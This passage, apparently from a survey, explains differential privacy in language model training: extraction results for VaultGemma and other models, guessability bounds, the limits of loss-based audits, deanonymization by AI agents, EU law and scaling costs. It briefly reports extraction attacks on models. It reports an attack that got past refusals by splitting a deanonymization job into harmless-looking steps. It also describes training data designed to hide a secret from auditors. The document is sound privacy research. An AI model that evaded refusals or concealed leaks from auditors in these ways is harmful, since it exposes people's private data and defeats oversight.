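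VaultGemma produced no matches of either kind. All the non-private Gemma models in the comparison produced some, though newer models produced fewer than older ones. Better training methods can't explain VaultGemma's result, because it used Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe, as well as its data.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, objected that a random sample of web text consists mostly of passages that occur only once, which models rarely memorize even without DP. They instead chose 14,460 passages that a model was likely to have memorized. Each was 100 tokens long and occurred at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Each passage's opening had only one continuation in the Pile. They excluded passages whose continuation was already contained in the opening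 or just repeated a few tokens.

| Model | Exact match, one attempt | Within 10%, one attempt | Exact match, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

When they asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of the passages exactly, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2.

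The two results are compatible because VaultGemma's guarantee covers one training sequence, and a passage that appears on many web pages is in many sequences. With five copies, group privacy weakens the guarantee from ε = 2 to ε = 10. DP-SGD clips the gradient of each copy, but the gradients of identical passages point in similar directions and add up. At VaultGemma's sampling rate, a passage with 100,000 copies would appear about four times in every batch. Together, those copies could contribute a gradient of length 4, while the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.614.

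A developer may well want the model to learn text this common. *dp sgd memorization* (Diwan and Alabi, 2025), a blog post about the same experiments, gives examples of what VaultGemma reproduced. One is the standard code that web pages use to load a popular software library, including a long checksum. Another is a set of stock comments from Apple's template for iPhone apps. Nobody could guess the checksum, so VaultGemma almost certainly saw it in training, but it is public and harmless.

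For most of the passages, it is less clear that VaultGemma trained on them. Diwan and colleagues had no access to its training data, so they could not confirm whether the passages were in it or how often they appeared. A model can sometimes complete a predictable passage it has never seen.

The 7.6% is also not a rate for ordinary text, because the passages come from a public extraction challenge run by Google researchers. The organisers picked passages that an older model, GPT-Neo, could reproduce exactly when given a long enough opening. The challenge's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, describes them as "somewhat easy-to-extract". The comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of DP either, because Gemma 2 has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma and Llama 3.2 had a different training recipe. VaultGemma is also less capable than its non-private counterparts, so it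 may be worse at completing any passage.

Diwan and colleagues also tried to get personal details out of VaultGemma with prompts such as "You can call Mark at". In 2 of 200 queries, the answer matched publicly available information about a real person. The researchers say this is not calibrated evidence of memorization, since they could not check the training data. The 1% rate is also hard to interpret because the queries repeated prompts. Six templates and ten first names give only 60 different prompts, and the researchers always took the model's most likely next token, so each prompt should have produced the same completion every time it was used.

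### Secrets repeated up to 50 times

Researchers who plant secrets in the training data know for certain that the secrets were there. Besides running membership tests, Noor and colleagues tried to extract the 800 email addresses and phone numbers they had planted in the fine-tuning data of four models. The attacker knew the text just before each secret and asked the model to continue that text.

After ordinary fine-tuning, the models reproduced a much larger share of the secrets that were repeated more often. Llama 3.2 reproduced 16% of the secrets that appeared five times, 64% of those that appeared ten times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Each group contained different secrets, so Noor and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2 on the same 50 secrets, varying the number of copies. It reproduced none of them when each appeared once, 36% with five copies, 90% with ten and 98% with 50.

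The four models included VaultGemma, to test whether its private pretraining would help. With ordinary fine-tuning, it reproduced 6% of the secrets that appeared 20 times and 46% of those that appeared 50 times. That was less than the other models reproduced, but DP during pretraining did not protect data that the model saw later without DP.

Clipping without noise was unreliable. With 20 copies of each secret, it cut Llama's reproduction rate from 95% to 39%, but with 50 copies Llama reproduced every secret. On Gemma 3, clipping raised the reproduction rate at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

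With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced any secret in three training runs each, a total of 9,600 attempts. Sampling ten random completions per secret also reproduced none. Tests at ε = 3 and ε = 8 gave the same result. The models could still output contact details when these were in the prompt. On a task that asked for the personal information in a passage, the private version of Gemma 2 scored 0.83, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary version. Che and colleagues also extracted nothing from a 410-million-parameter model that they fine-tuned with DP, at values of ε from 0.05 to 16 and with up to eight copies of each secret.

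As with membership inference, this is far better protection than group privacy guarantees at 50 copies. But only 80 of the secrets appeared 50 times, and finding none of those 80 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. Noor and colleagues also used batches of only 64 examples, so each update contained a lot of noise relative to what the model could learn. A developer who used larger batches at the same ε would get a better model, which might also learn more of the repeated secrets. In addition, the same piece of code can appear on far more than 50 web pages.

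Removing duplicates before training makes the guarantee more useful because each piece of text then appears in fewer sequences. Xiong and colleagues cite a study in which models trained on text with duplicates generated ten times as many memorized tokens as models trained on deduplicated text. However, software that removes duplicate passages will miss a phone number that Alice wrote in ten different emails.

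### How guessable the secret was

Che and colleagues prove a bound that covers every prompt, not just the particular ones used in these experiments. The bound depends on how easily the attacker could have guessed the secret without the model.

They measure this by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely value. A random four-digit PIN has a min-entropy of log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. But people do not choose PINs at random. If one person in ten chose the same PIN, the min-entropy would be only 3.3 bits, even with 10,000 possible PINs.

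Suppose Alice's secret has a min-entropy of H bits and the attacker may make m guesses. If the model never trained on her record, he succeeds with probability at most m · 2^(−H). Under pure DP, in which δ = 0, training on the record can multiply that by at most e^ε. To keep his chance at or below some risk τ, it is therefore enough that e^ε · m · 2^(−H) ≤ τ. Taking logarithms gives

H ≥ ε·log₂e + log₂(m/τ)

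The number m counts only the attacker's final guesses, so he can send the model as many prompts as he likes before making them.

For one guess and a 1% risk, log₂(m/τ) is about 6.6 bits, and each unit of ε adds another 1.44. The rule then gives the following results for a random PIN and a random nine-digit number, which has 29.9 bits:

| Guarantee for one record | Records containing the secret | Bits required | Random four-digit PIN (13.3 bits) | Random nine-digit number (29.9 bits) |
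|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 | 1 | 9.5 | protected | protected |
| ε = 8 | 1 | 18.2 | no assurance | protected |
| ε = 2 | 10 | 35.5 | no assurance | no assurance |

With ten copies, group privacy raises ε from 2 to 20, so the first term of the rule grows from 2.9 bits to 28.9. The bound on the attacker's chance of guessing the nine-digit number rises to about 49%. The number would meet the 1% limit with up to eight copies, but with ten, a random number needs 11 digits to meet it.

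A secret that fails the test may still be hard to extract. Che and colleagues show that the threshold is exact when all values of the secret are equally likely, meaning that below it, some procedure with the stated ε would leak the secret more often than the risk limit allows. DP-SGD may leak much less than that procedure. For example, if the training run also satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1.67, their formula for that guarantee lowers the limit for the PIN at ε = 8 from about 30% to about 2%.

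A nonzero δ adds to the attacker's maximum chance of success. VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is negligible for a secret that appears in one sequence, but if the secret appears in ten sequences, group privacy raises δ to about 0.8%, which by itself uses up most of a 1% risk limit.

A guessable secret can also make an extraction attack look more successful than it was. In one experiment, Che and colleagues released noisy counts, with ε = 1, from a dataset containing a secret with a min-entropy of only 2.5 bits. An attacker with four guesses found the secret 41% of the time, but would have found it about 36% of the time without seeing the counts, so they helped little. With a random 10-bit secret, the attacker succeeded 1% of the time.

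This helps explain an apparent contradiction between two papers. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) argue in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that a DP-trained model can still be at high risk of extraction, because DP limits how well an attacker can distinguish two datasets, which is different from limiting extraction. Che and colleagues answer that whenever a DP model leaks a secret more often than the chosen risk limit, the secret must have been too guessable to meet their condition. The papers define extraction differently: Liu and colleagues count how many queries it takes to make the model output a protected string, while Che and colleagues limit only the final guesses. But both conclude that a small ε does not protect a secret that was already easy to guess.

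### Real secrets are easier to guess than random ones

Many tests of extraction plant random numbers, which can mislead about how well DP protects real secrets. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) calculates how small ε has to be for different kinds of secret. Its bounds allow δ to be above zero and some values to be much more common than others. The paper accepts a model that closes up to 5% of the gap between an attacker's original chance of success and certainty, so an attacker who started with a 20% chance could reach 24%.

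For the most guessable secret of each kind, and with δ = 10⁻⁵, they found these limits:

- a random nine-digit number: ε up to 17.8
- a name in an Enron email, which an attacker could partly guess from the surrounding text: ε up to 2.37
- a nine-digit password that people chose themselves: ε up to 0.25

The limit for passwords is so low because some people choose common ones such as "123456789". At ε = 1, the attacker's possible gain was far below 5% for a password of median popularity but 24% for the most popular one. The same ε can therefore protect two people very differently, depending on what they wrote. The calculation for passwords assumes that their popularity follows a standard mathematical pattern, and the calculation for names relies on GPT-2's estimate of which names fit the text.

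Swanberg and colleagues also attacked versions of GPT-2 they fine-tuned with DP on 100 planted secrets. At ε = 10, the attack recovered far fewer secrets than the best possible attack on an idealised version of the noise. They attribute the difference partly to the attacker seeing only the finished model, which may have forgotten secrets learned early in training.

### When loss and extraction disagree

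Calculating a model's loss on a record takes much less work than trying to extract the record, so many audits rely on loss. But a low loss on Alice's message does not mean an attacker can extract it.

Noor and colleagues tested how well various scores predict which secrets planted in the training data a model will reproduce. Across the models trained without noise, a score based on loss had an AUC of 0.69, and a recent membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.54. In separate tests, the same attack had distinguished training examples from other examples with an AUC above 0.96 on several non-private models. The attack could detect that a model had trained on a phone number but could barely predict whether the model would output it.

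Che and colleagues prove that the two kinds of test can disagree completely. A loss-based audit uses only the probabilities the model gives each word of a record as it reads them in order, and this can produce a false alarm. Suppose the model has narrowed each of the eight words in a secret to two equally likely candidates, one of them correct. The loss on the secret is then unusually low, so the audit flags it. But there are 2⁸ = 256 equally likely versions, so an attacker with one guess has a 1 in 256 chance of recovering the secret. When Che and colleagues trained a language model on data designed to create 256 such versions, 16 guesses recovered the secret in 1 of 16 trials, as the calculation predicts.

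An audit can also miss a real leak. A model may reveal a secret in response to an unrelated prompt while behaving normally on the text of the original record. Che and colleagues deliberately designed training data to produce such models. The secret came out on almost every attempt with the unrelated prompt, but almost never when the model was prompted with the secret's own opening. Common membership tests detected nearly all secrets of 16 tokens but did only modestly better than chance on secrets of one or two tokens. There is no evidence that ordinary training creates this kind of leak by accident, but someone who controls the training could hide a secret from an auditor or pass a check that the model has forgotten it.

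A correct DP guarantee does not have this blind spot, because it covers every prompt.

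## Which privacy harms lie outside the guarantee?

A DP guarantee covers every prompt that anyone could give a model, but it limits only what leaks because one privacy unit was in the training data. A model may still guess things about Alice from facts about people in general, or repeat what her friends wrote about her. Someone may also read her messages on the trainer's servers.

### Inference from general patterns

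*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a forum user who complains about a junction where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user came from Melbourne, where this manoeuvre is particularly common. A model needs some knowledge of Melbourne's traffic to infer this, which it can learn from many web pages without training on anything the user wrote. DP permits this inference, just as it permits a study to find that smoking goes with lung disease, because neither depends on any one person's data.

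Staab and colleagues also tested models on 520 real Reddit profiles. They read the comments and labelled attributes such as age, income and place of birth, then asked nine models to guess them. GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5% of the labels with its first guess, though some labels may be wrong because they were the researchers' judgements. When commercial software removed places, dates, organisations and similar details from the comments first, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The software helped most where people had stated an attribute outright, and much less where slang or other indirect clues revealed it.

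Newer models can find names as well as attributes. For *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They gave an AI agent with web search a description of each user, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users weren't trying to hide, so the agent would probably identify fewer people who were. The team also re-identified the nine scientists in Anthropic's interview dataset. They write that their models use the same clues as a skilled investigator, and that the main change is the much lower cost.

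Private training can't prevent this, because the attacker supplies the text. Developers can train models to refuse such requests, but in the 2023 tests Meta's models refused none of them and Google's refused only 10.7%. An earlier attack on the scientists' interviews got around refusals by splitting the job into harmless-looking steps. Lermen and colleagues note that for structured data such as film ratings, the only defence that generally worked was not releasing the data. They think text may need similar caution, although text is also what makes online communities valuable.

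EU regulators distinguish between a general pattern and the records behind it, much as DP does. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, gives an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). A bank's anonymised loan records show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, so the bank rates a new applicant with those attributes as high-risk. In the EDPB's view, this inference doesn't make the old loan records personal data, because they never included the applicant. But the rating is personal data about the applicant, so privacy law can still limit what the bank does with it.

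### Secrets that several people know

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Alice texts Bob that she is getting a divorce. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing Alice's messages from the training data would leave Bob's question, which indirectly reveals the divorce. Removing their whole conversation would still leave the one between Bob and Charlie. User-level DP compares training with and without what Alice wrote, so her guarantee doesn't limit what the model learns about her from Bob and Charlie. Group privacy still gives her some protection through their guarantees.

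The formal protection disappears for very large groups. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, for over a year before publishing anything. If a developer had trained a model on their emails with a user-level ε of 1, the group privacy bound for the investigation would have been an ε of about 300, which is too large to offer meaningful protection. A model should learn a topic that 300 people write about, and DP training does not distinguish confidential topics from common knowledge.

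Brown and colleagues argue that information can remain sensitive no matter how many people know it. A larger privacy unit sometimes helps. For example, if employees share the number of a company credit card, a guarantee for the whole company covers it. But a developer couldn't identify Alice's friends as a unit in advance. Ideally, the guarantee would compare training with and without every mention of one secret. Someone would then have to find all those mentions, including Bob's question about custody, and DP was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

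Asking for permission is also difficult, since Bob can consent for himself but not for Alice. Brown and colleagues therefore want developers to train shared models only on text that its writers intended for the public. A developer could still adapt a model to one person's private messages if only that person uses the result. These limits would solve the problem of shared secrets but rule out most of the training for which developers want DP. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that, for an individual user, a model trained with DP is better than one trained without it.

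### Public data and the tokenizer

Many developers train a model on public web text without DP, then fine-tune it with DP on private data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object to calling the result private. In their example, a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chats with an ε of 0.1 and tells them the model preserves their privacy. A user, Peter W., types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly, then adds his fax number and his postal and email addresses. The company says this is not a violation, because he had once put his number in a report to the government and the guarantee covers only the chats.

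The company is imaginary, but Peter W. is real, and GPT-2 has memorized his number. GPT-2 also trained on a transcript of several thousand chat messages whose writers probably didn't know that anyone had published them. In another reported case, a GitHub user accidentally uploaded the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The coding assistant Copilot memorized the key, and another user withdrew money from the wallet.

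Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a model on information that was already public can add to the harm of publishing it. They compare this to doxxing, in which someone gathers scattered details about a person and posts them where they are easy to find. Doxxing does harm even if every detail was already public, and a popular model can likewise bring a phone number to people who would never have seen the original report. Explaining the guarantee better is unlikely to be enough, because people already struggle to understand DP and would also have to know which of their data the developer considers public. If a "private" model leaks their details, they may stop trusting DP where organisations use it properly, such as in a census.

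EU law supports part of this argument. It sometimes lets organisations use sensitive data, such as health information, if the person has "manifestly" made it public. In its Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, the EDPB (2024) points out that data doesn't meet this condition just because it is accessible online.

The objection is a good reason to change the label, but not to give up private fine-tuning, which still protects the chats. A company could say that its guarantee covers chat messages and not the web pages behind the original model. To protect the people on those web pages, developers have several options, none of them complete:

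- **Pretraining with DP.** Google did this for VaultGemma, whose developers warn in *VaultGemma* that private fine-tuning alone can give "a false sense of security". VaultGemma's guarantee would cover Peter W.'s number in a single training sequence, but would protect it much less if it were on dozens of pages. Tramèr and colleagues regard guarantees for single sentences as insufficient unless the developer first removes other references to the same secret.
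- **Filtering.** VaultGemma's developers also removed certain personal information before training, which complements DP but can't replace it.
- **Choosing safer data.** Wikipedia, for example, has editors who check its content, and some people may agree to the use of their writing. Tramèr and colleagues think it is an open question whether such sources are enough for a useful model. The request for consent also has to be clear. Someone who agrees to "share your data to help improve this product" may expect the developer to see the data, but not other users.

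Even VaultGemma's guarantee doesn't cover its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary from strings that are common in a large sample of text. VaultGemma has the same tokenizer as Google's earlier Gemma models, with about 256,000 entries, and Google built it without DP. If somebody's unusual username had occurred often enough in the sample, it could in principle have become an entry that anyone can read. The risk is probably small, because a string has to be very common to get into the vocabulary. A developer could avoid it by building the vocabulary from text that isn't sensitive.

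### Prompts, retrieved documents and logs

Training with DP doesn't protect information given to the finished model in a prompt. If a clinic's assistant looks up Alice's medical record and adds it to the prompt, the model can quote her diagnosis to whoever is asking, however small its ε. Noor and colleagues' private models could likewise repeat contact details from a prompt.

The company that runs the model also receives the prompt. *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) mentions Samsung employees who entered confidential meeting records and details of unreleased products into a language model. Assistants can now expose information that users didn't type for the task at hand. According to *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026), assistants store facts about a user across sessions, add those facts to each new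 request, and often forward the whole prompt to a larger model on someone else's servers. If the company logs these prompts and later trains on them with DP, the guarantee covers the new model but not the logs.

Most of the remedies are ordinary security measures. The clinic can check who is asking before the assistant retrieves a record, and the company can delete its logs quickly or offer a model that runs on the user's own device. Leaving out the facts a user wants to withhold may not be enough. Li and colleagues show this with a user who shares an occupation but not a work history, since the occupation is a strong clue to the work history. Some forms of DP also apply at this stage and randomise the prompt before it leaves the user's device. Batan Arachchige and colleagues change characters at random so that the remote model can repair common words but rarely names. Li and colleagues replace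 withheld facts with randomly chosen broad categories, such as an occupation group.

### The organisation that holds the data

Under central DP, the company training the model still holds everyone's original messages, which an employee can read, a hacker can steal or a court can order the company to hand over. Tramèr and colleagues argue that private training can reduce people's privacy overall if it encourages companies to collect data that would otherwise have stayed on people's devices.

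Tramèr and colleagues describe a company that can reach the accuracy it needs in two ways. It can fine-tune a very large model with DP, which protects the people in the training data. But that model is too big to run on a phone, so users have to send their messages to the company's servers. Or it can fine-tune a small model without DP. Users can run that model on their phones and keep their messages to themselves, but it may reveal its training data. The choice was starker in 2022, when a typical language model for phones had about 25 million parameters and the largest models had more than 500 billion. In a later version of their paper, Tramèr and colleagues note the growing interest in small, powerful models that run on users' devices.

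Local DP is too noisy to solve this problem for large models, and the largest models are too big for federated learning on phones. Cryptographic methods can in principle let a company compute on data that it can't read, but Tramèr and colleagues judged them several orders of magnitude too slow for large models. Trusted execution environments are currently the most practical answer, and some companies already use them with DP.

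### Consent, purpose and deletion

DP also doesn't give a developer the right to use the data. Brown and colleagues cite Crisis Text Line, a helpline that admitted sharing data to help a for-profit company train language models for customer service. DP could have limited what those models revealed about any one person, but people in a crisis still hadn't sent their messages to help train customer service models.

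In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so whether it covers a model depends on whether the model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion says that models trained on personal data aren't always anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. National authorities have to decide case by case. Some models can't count as anonymous however they are trained, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice.

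Under the opinion's test for other models, the likelihood of getting personal data about people in the training set must be insignificant, both through deliberate extraction and through ordinary queries, according to Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, a law firm's summary. PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models* lists DP among the measures that authorities should consider, along with using less data and testing the model against extraction attacks. So DP can support a claim of anonymity, but stating an ε is not enough to establish it.

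The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines contain a test that resembles the definition of DP. It compares the results of applying the same anonymisation process to a dataset and to a copy without any data relating to a man called John Smith. If an inference about him works in the same way with both results, it comes from knowledge of the population and doesn't count against anonymity. A small user-level ε would be good evidence that a model passes, but user-level DP removes only the data John Smith contributed, while the EDPB's copy also leaves out what other people wrote about him. A model that reveals Alice's divorce through her friends' messages could therefore satisfy user-level DP and fail the EDPB's test. VaultGemma's guarantee is even further from the EDPB's test, since it covers the removal of only one sequence.

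The draft doesn't say how similar the two results have to be. *Anonymisation After SRB*, from the newsletter digidata, points out that the draft also doesn't tell organisations when to use DP. The final version may differ, as the public consultation ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026).

Under the draft, data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. A company that downloads a DP-trained model might be free to treat it as anonymous, while the trainer still holds the original messages and must handle them under the GDPR. Anonymising data also needs its own legal basis, so training with DP doesn't make unlawful collection of messages lawful. The EDPB also warns organisations not to use words like "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, which is close to Tramèr and colleagues' complaint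 about the word "private".

Suppose Alice asks the company to erase her data. Training with DP doesn't delete her messages from the company's servers. The EDPB notes that anonymisation without deleting the original data doesn't help meet the storage limitation principle, which says organisations shouldn't keep personal data longer than they need it. If Alice has a right to erasure, the company has to delete the messages and leave them out of future training.

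It is less clear whether the company must also do something about the model it has already trained. *Large language models and data protection*, by the campaign group Privacy International, argues that AI companies struggle to respect people's data rights because of how language models work. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, so Alice's request shouldn't affect it. If it isn't, the company could argue that user-level DP has already achieved most of what retraining would, because the same model could almost as easily have come from a run without her data. This argument is strong at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 8 the company would need other evidence. The EDPB's draft guidelines don't settle the question, because they expressly give no guidance on laws that require organisations to erase the original data.

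## What does the guarantee cost in quality and computing?

Clipping and noise both make a privately trained model worse. Clipping biases training by changing the average direction in which the records push the model. Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch has ten records, nine with a gradient of 1 and one with a gradient of −20, so the average is −1.1. With a clipping limit of 1, the −20 shrinks to −1 and the average becomes +0.8, so the model moves in the opposite direction. The bias remains if more records are collected in the same proportions. Raising the limit corrects it, but the noise grows in proportion to the limit.

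Noise adds variance by pushing every update in a random direction. Larger batches reduce this effect, but they take more computing, and the benefit eventually runs out unless the dataset grows too. Developers can therefore recover some quality by adding computing or data, and much more by adding both.

In ordinary training, doubling the batch size and halving the number of steps gives about the same model, up to a certain batch size. This does not hold with DP, because every step adds its own noise. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) measured the effect on a GPT-style model with 30 million parameters. The best batch size rose from between 32 and 64 without DP to between 1,024 and 4,096 with it. At every batch size, the privacy noise was roughly 10 to 100 times the maximum possible noise from random variation between batches.

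The same experiments compared four optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. Without DP, the loss of the newer optimizer Muon was 0.9 lower than that of plain gradient descent. With DP, their losses were all within 0.25 of each other when each optimizer used its best batch size. Better optimizers can still help a little with DP, as in *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon* (2026), where averaging over earlier steps raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts, by 0.5 to 2.6 points on two text-generation datasets.

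### Scaling laws for private pretraining

Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. For private training, McKenna and colleagues fitted a law that predicts loss from the number of parameters, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio.

They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters on a dataset of about 3.3 billion words. Each model size was run without noise and at 18 noise-batch ratios, each half the one before, for up to 128,000 steps. The researchers smoothed the measurements so that extra noise never appeared to help and extra steps never appeared to hurt. To predict longer runs, they fitted the curve

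L = E + A/T^α

where L is the loss, T the number of steps, and E, A and α are constants for each combination of model size and noise level.

A developer can use the law to plan a training run before accessing any private data. Training takes about 6·M·B·S·T operations, where M is the number of parameters, B the batch size, S the sequence length in tokens and T the number of steps. The developer lists many combinations of M, B and T that fit the computing budget and uses a privacy accountant to calculate the noise-batch ratio each one requires, given the chosen ε and the size of the dataset. The developer then uses the law to predict the loss for each combination and picks the one with the lowest. Clipping and adding noise hardly change the amount of arithmetic, so most of the extra computing goes into larger batches.

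The best private models were much smaller than ordinary scaling laws recommend. With 10²² training operations, the best private model had about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for ordinary training. The best ratio of training tokens to parameters was also far higher, typically between 1,000 and 100,000 for ε between 1 and 10, compared with about 20 for ordinary training. These token counts include repeated use of the same text.

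Beyond a certain point, more computing hardly improves a private model at all. The following predictions from McKenna and colleagues show where that point lies, with δ = 10⁻⁸ and one sequence of 512 tokens per person:

| People in the dataset | ε | Useful computing (operations) | Best model size (parameters) | Batch size | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 78,000 | 3.73 |
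| 10 million | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 2.81 |
| 10 million | 16 | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 70 million | 740,000 | 2.15 |
| 10 million | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 220,000 | 2.26 |
| 100 million | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 1.66 |

A loss of 3.73 means the model typically gives the correct hidden word a probability of about 2%. At a loss of 1.66, the probability is about 19%. A developer with data from 10 million people would have to raise ε from 4 to 64 to reach a loss of 1.66, while one with data from 100 million could reach it with an ε of 4. Having ten times as many people therefore lowers the loss about as much as raising ε 16-fold, without weakening anyone's guarantee.

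The table also shows why raising ε is of limited use by itself. With 10 million people, getting the full benefit of raising ε from 1 to 4 takes ten times the computing. If the batch stays small, a larger ε doesn't let the developer remove much noise. For example, in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, raising ε from 1 to 8 only halved the noise multiplier. McKenna and colleagues found that even at ε = 1,000, which guarantees almost nothing, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than the ratio in ordinary training.

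Developers who ignore these differences waste a lot of computing. McKenna and colleagues compared three plans that each used 10¹⁹ operations on data from 10 million people. One plan, which followed ordinary scaling laws, used a 335-million-parameter model and batches of 1,295 and gave very poor results at most values of ε. The best of the three was no better than a plan that followed the private scaling law and used a fifth of the computing.

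Scaling laws for differentially private training suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally takes data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. For the same number of operations, the best choice under an ordinary scaling law would be a model of about 20 billion parameters trained on about 2 billion examples.

These predictions come from one family of models and one dataset. They also assume that batch size matters only through the noise-batch ratio, which McKenna and colleagues found wasn't quite true when they tested their smallest model. At moderate and high noise levels, smaller batches gave a lower loss for the same ratio, and the researchers could not fully explain why. Even so, VaultGemma's developers predicted their model's final loss to within 1% using a revised version of the method with more careful tuning of the learning rate.

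### What VaultGemma lost

Google compared VaultGemma with GPT-2 1.5B, which OpenAI released in 2019, and with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model about the same size as VaultGemma. The scores below are percentages from the technical report on *VaultGemma*, and the full benchmark names come from Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*.

| Benchmark | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
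|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| ARC-E (easier school science questions) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-C (harder school science questions) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

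VaultGemma does worst on the harder science questions (ARC-C), where it barely beats guessing. Its BoolQ score is also weaker than it looks, because always answering "yes" would score about 62%. GPT-2's ARC-C score looks doubtful, since it is higher than Gemma 3's even though GPT-2 trails Gemma 3 by 20 points on the easier questions.

When Google announced *VaultGemma*, it described the model as about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. That is a fair summary of the scores, though VaultGemma is well behind GPT-2 on HellaSwag and ahead of it on TriviaQA. The comparison gives little indication of how much computing the guarantee requires, because VaultGemma was trained on far more text than GPT-2.

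The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 doesn't isolate DP's effect on quality either. VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and training recipe, so some of Gemma 3's lead probably comes from improvements made since then. Measuring the effect of DP alone would require training the same model on the same data without clipping or noise, and Google has not published such a comparison.

In another respect, comparing two models of equal size understates the quality lost to DP. By the formula above, VaultGemma's training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations and processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or about 53,000 tokens per parameter. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computing would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters. A developer who didn't need DP could therefore use it to train a far more capable model than Gemma 3 1B.

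VaultGemma also had the advantage of a small privacy unit, the sequence. Its dataset contained about 12.7 billion sequences, more than the number of people on Earth, so no developer could train on as many units if each unit were a person. A user-level version would need more noise or a larger ε, and would probably be a worse model.

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it described the model as the largest and best-performing open language model pretrained entirely with DP. As of December 2026, no larger or better one appears to have replaced it. In the conference talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026), one of VaultGemma's developers, still used the model as evidence that DP works at production scale.

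### Why fine-tuning costs less

Private fine-tuning of an existing model usually gives much better results than private pretraining. The existing model already encodes grammar and many facts, so the private data is needed only to adapt it to a task or a style, which takes fewer noisy steps. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

Developers can reduce the noise further by training fewer parameters. In LoRA, they freeze each large matrix of parameters W and train a correction BA, where B and A are much thinner matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million parameters. A correction of rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, contains 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so the noise is 16 times shorter. The guarantee stays the same, since it doesn't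 depend on the number of parameters.

Two papers from 2022 established this approach. Yu, Naik and colleagues added noise only to small modules such as LoRA, according to Zheng and colleagues. Li, Tramèr and colleagues argued that training all parameters was still essential in many areas, and introduced ghost clipping to save memory.

Later evidence is mixed on whether training fewer parameters is better. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) compared several methods on a standard collection of newspaper text at ε = 5. Perplexity was 53.8 with LoRA and about 47.8 when all the parameters were trained. A more compact relative of LoRA reached 48.7 with only about 65,600 trainable parameters, so the choice of parameters matters as well as their number. But Marek and colleagues found that LoRA offered the best balance of privacy and quality among the methods they tried on Pythia 1B.

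LoRA also keeps the amount of computing manageable. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), a study of factual errors, private fine-tuning of each model took about 24 hours on one data-centre graphics processor, with batches of 4,096 and 20 passes through the data.

### Recent fine-tuning results

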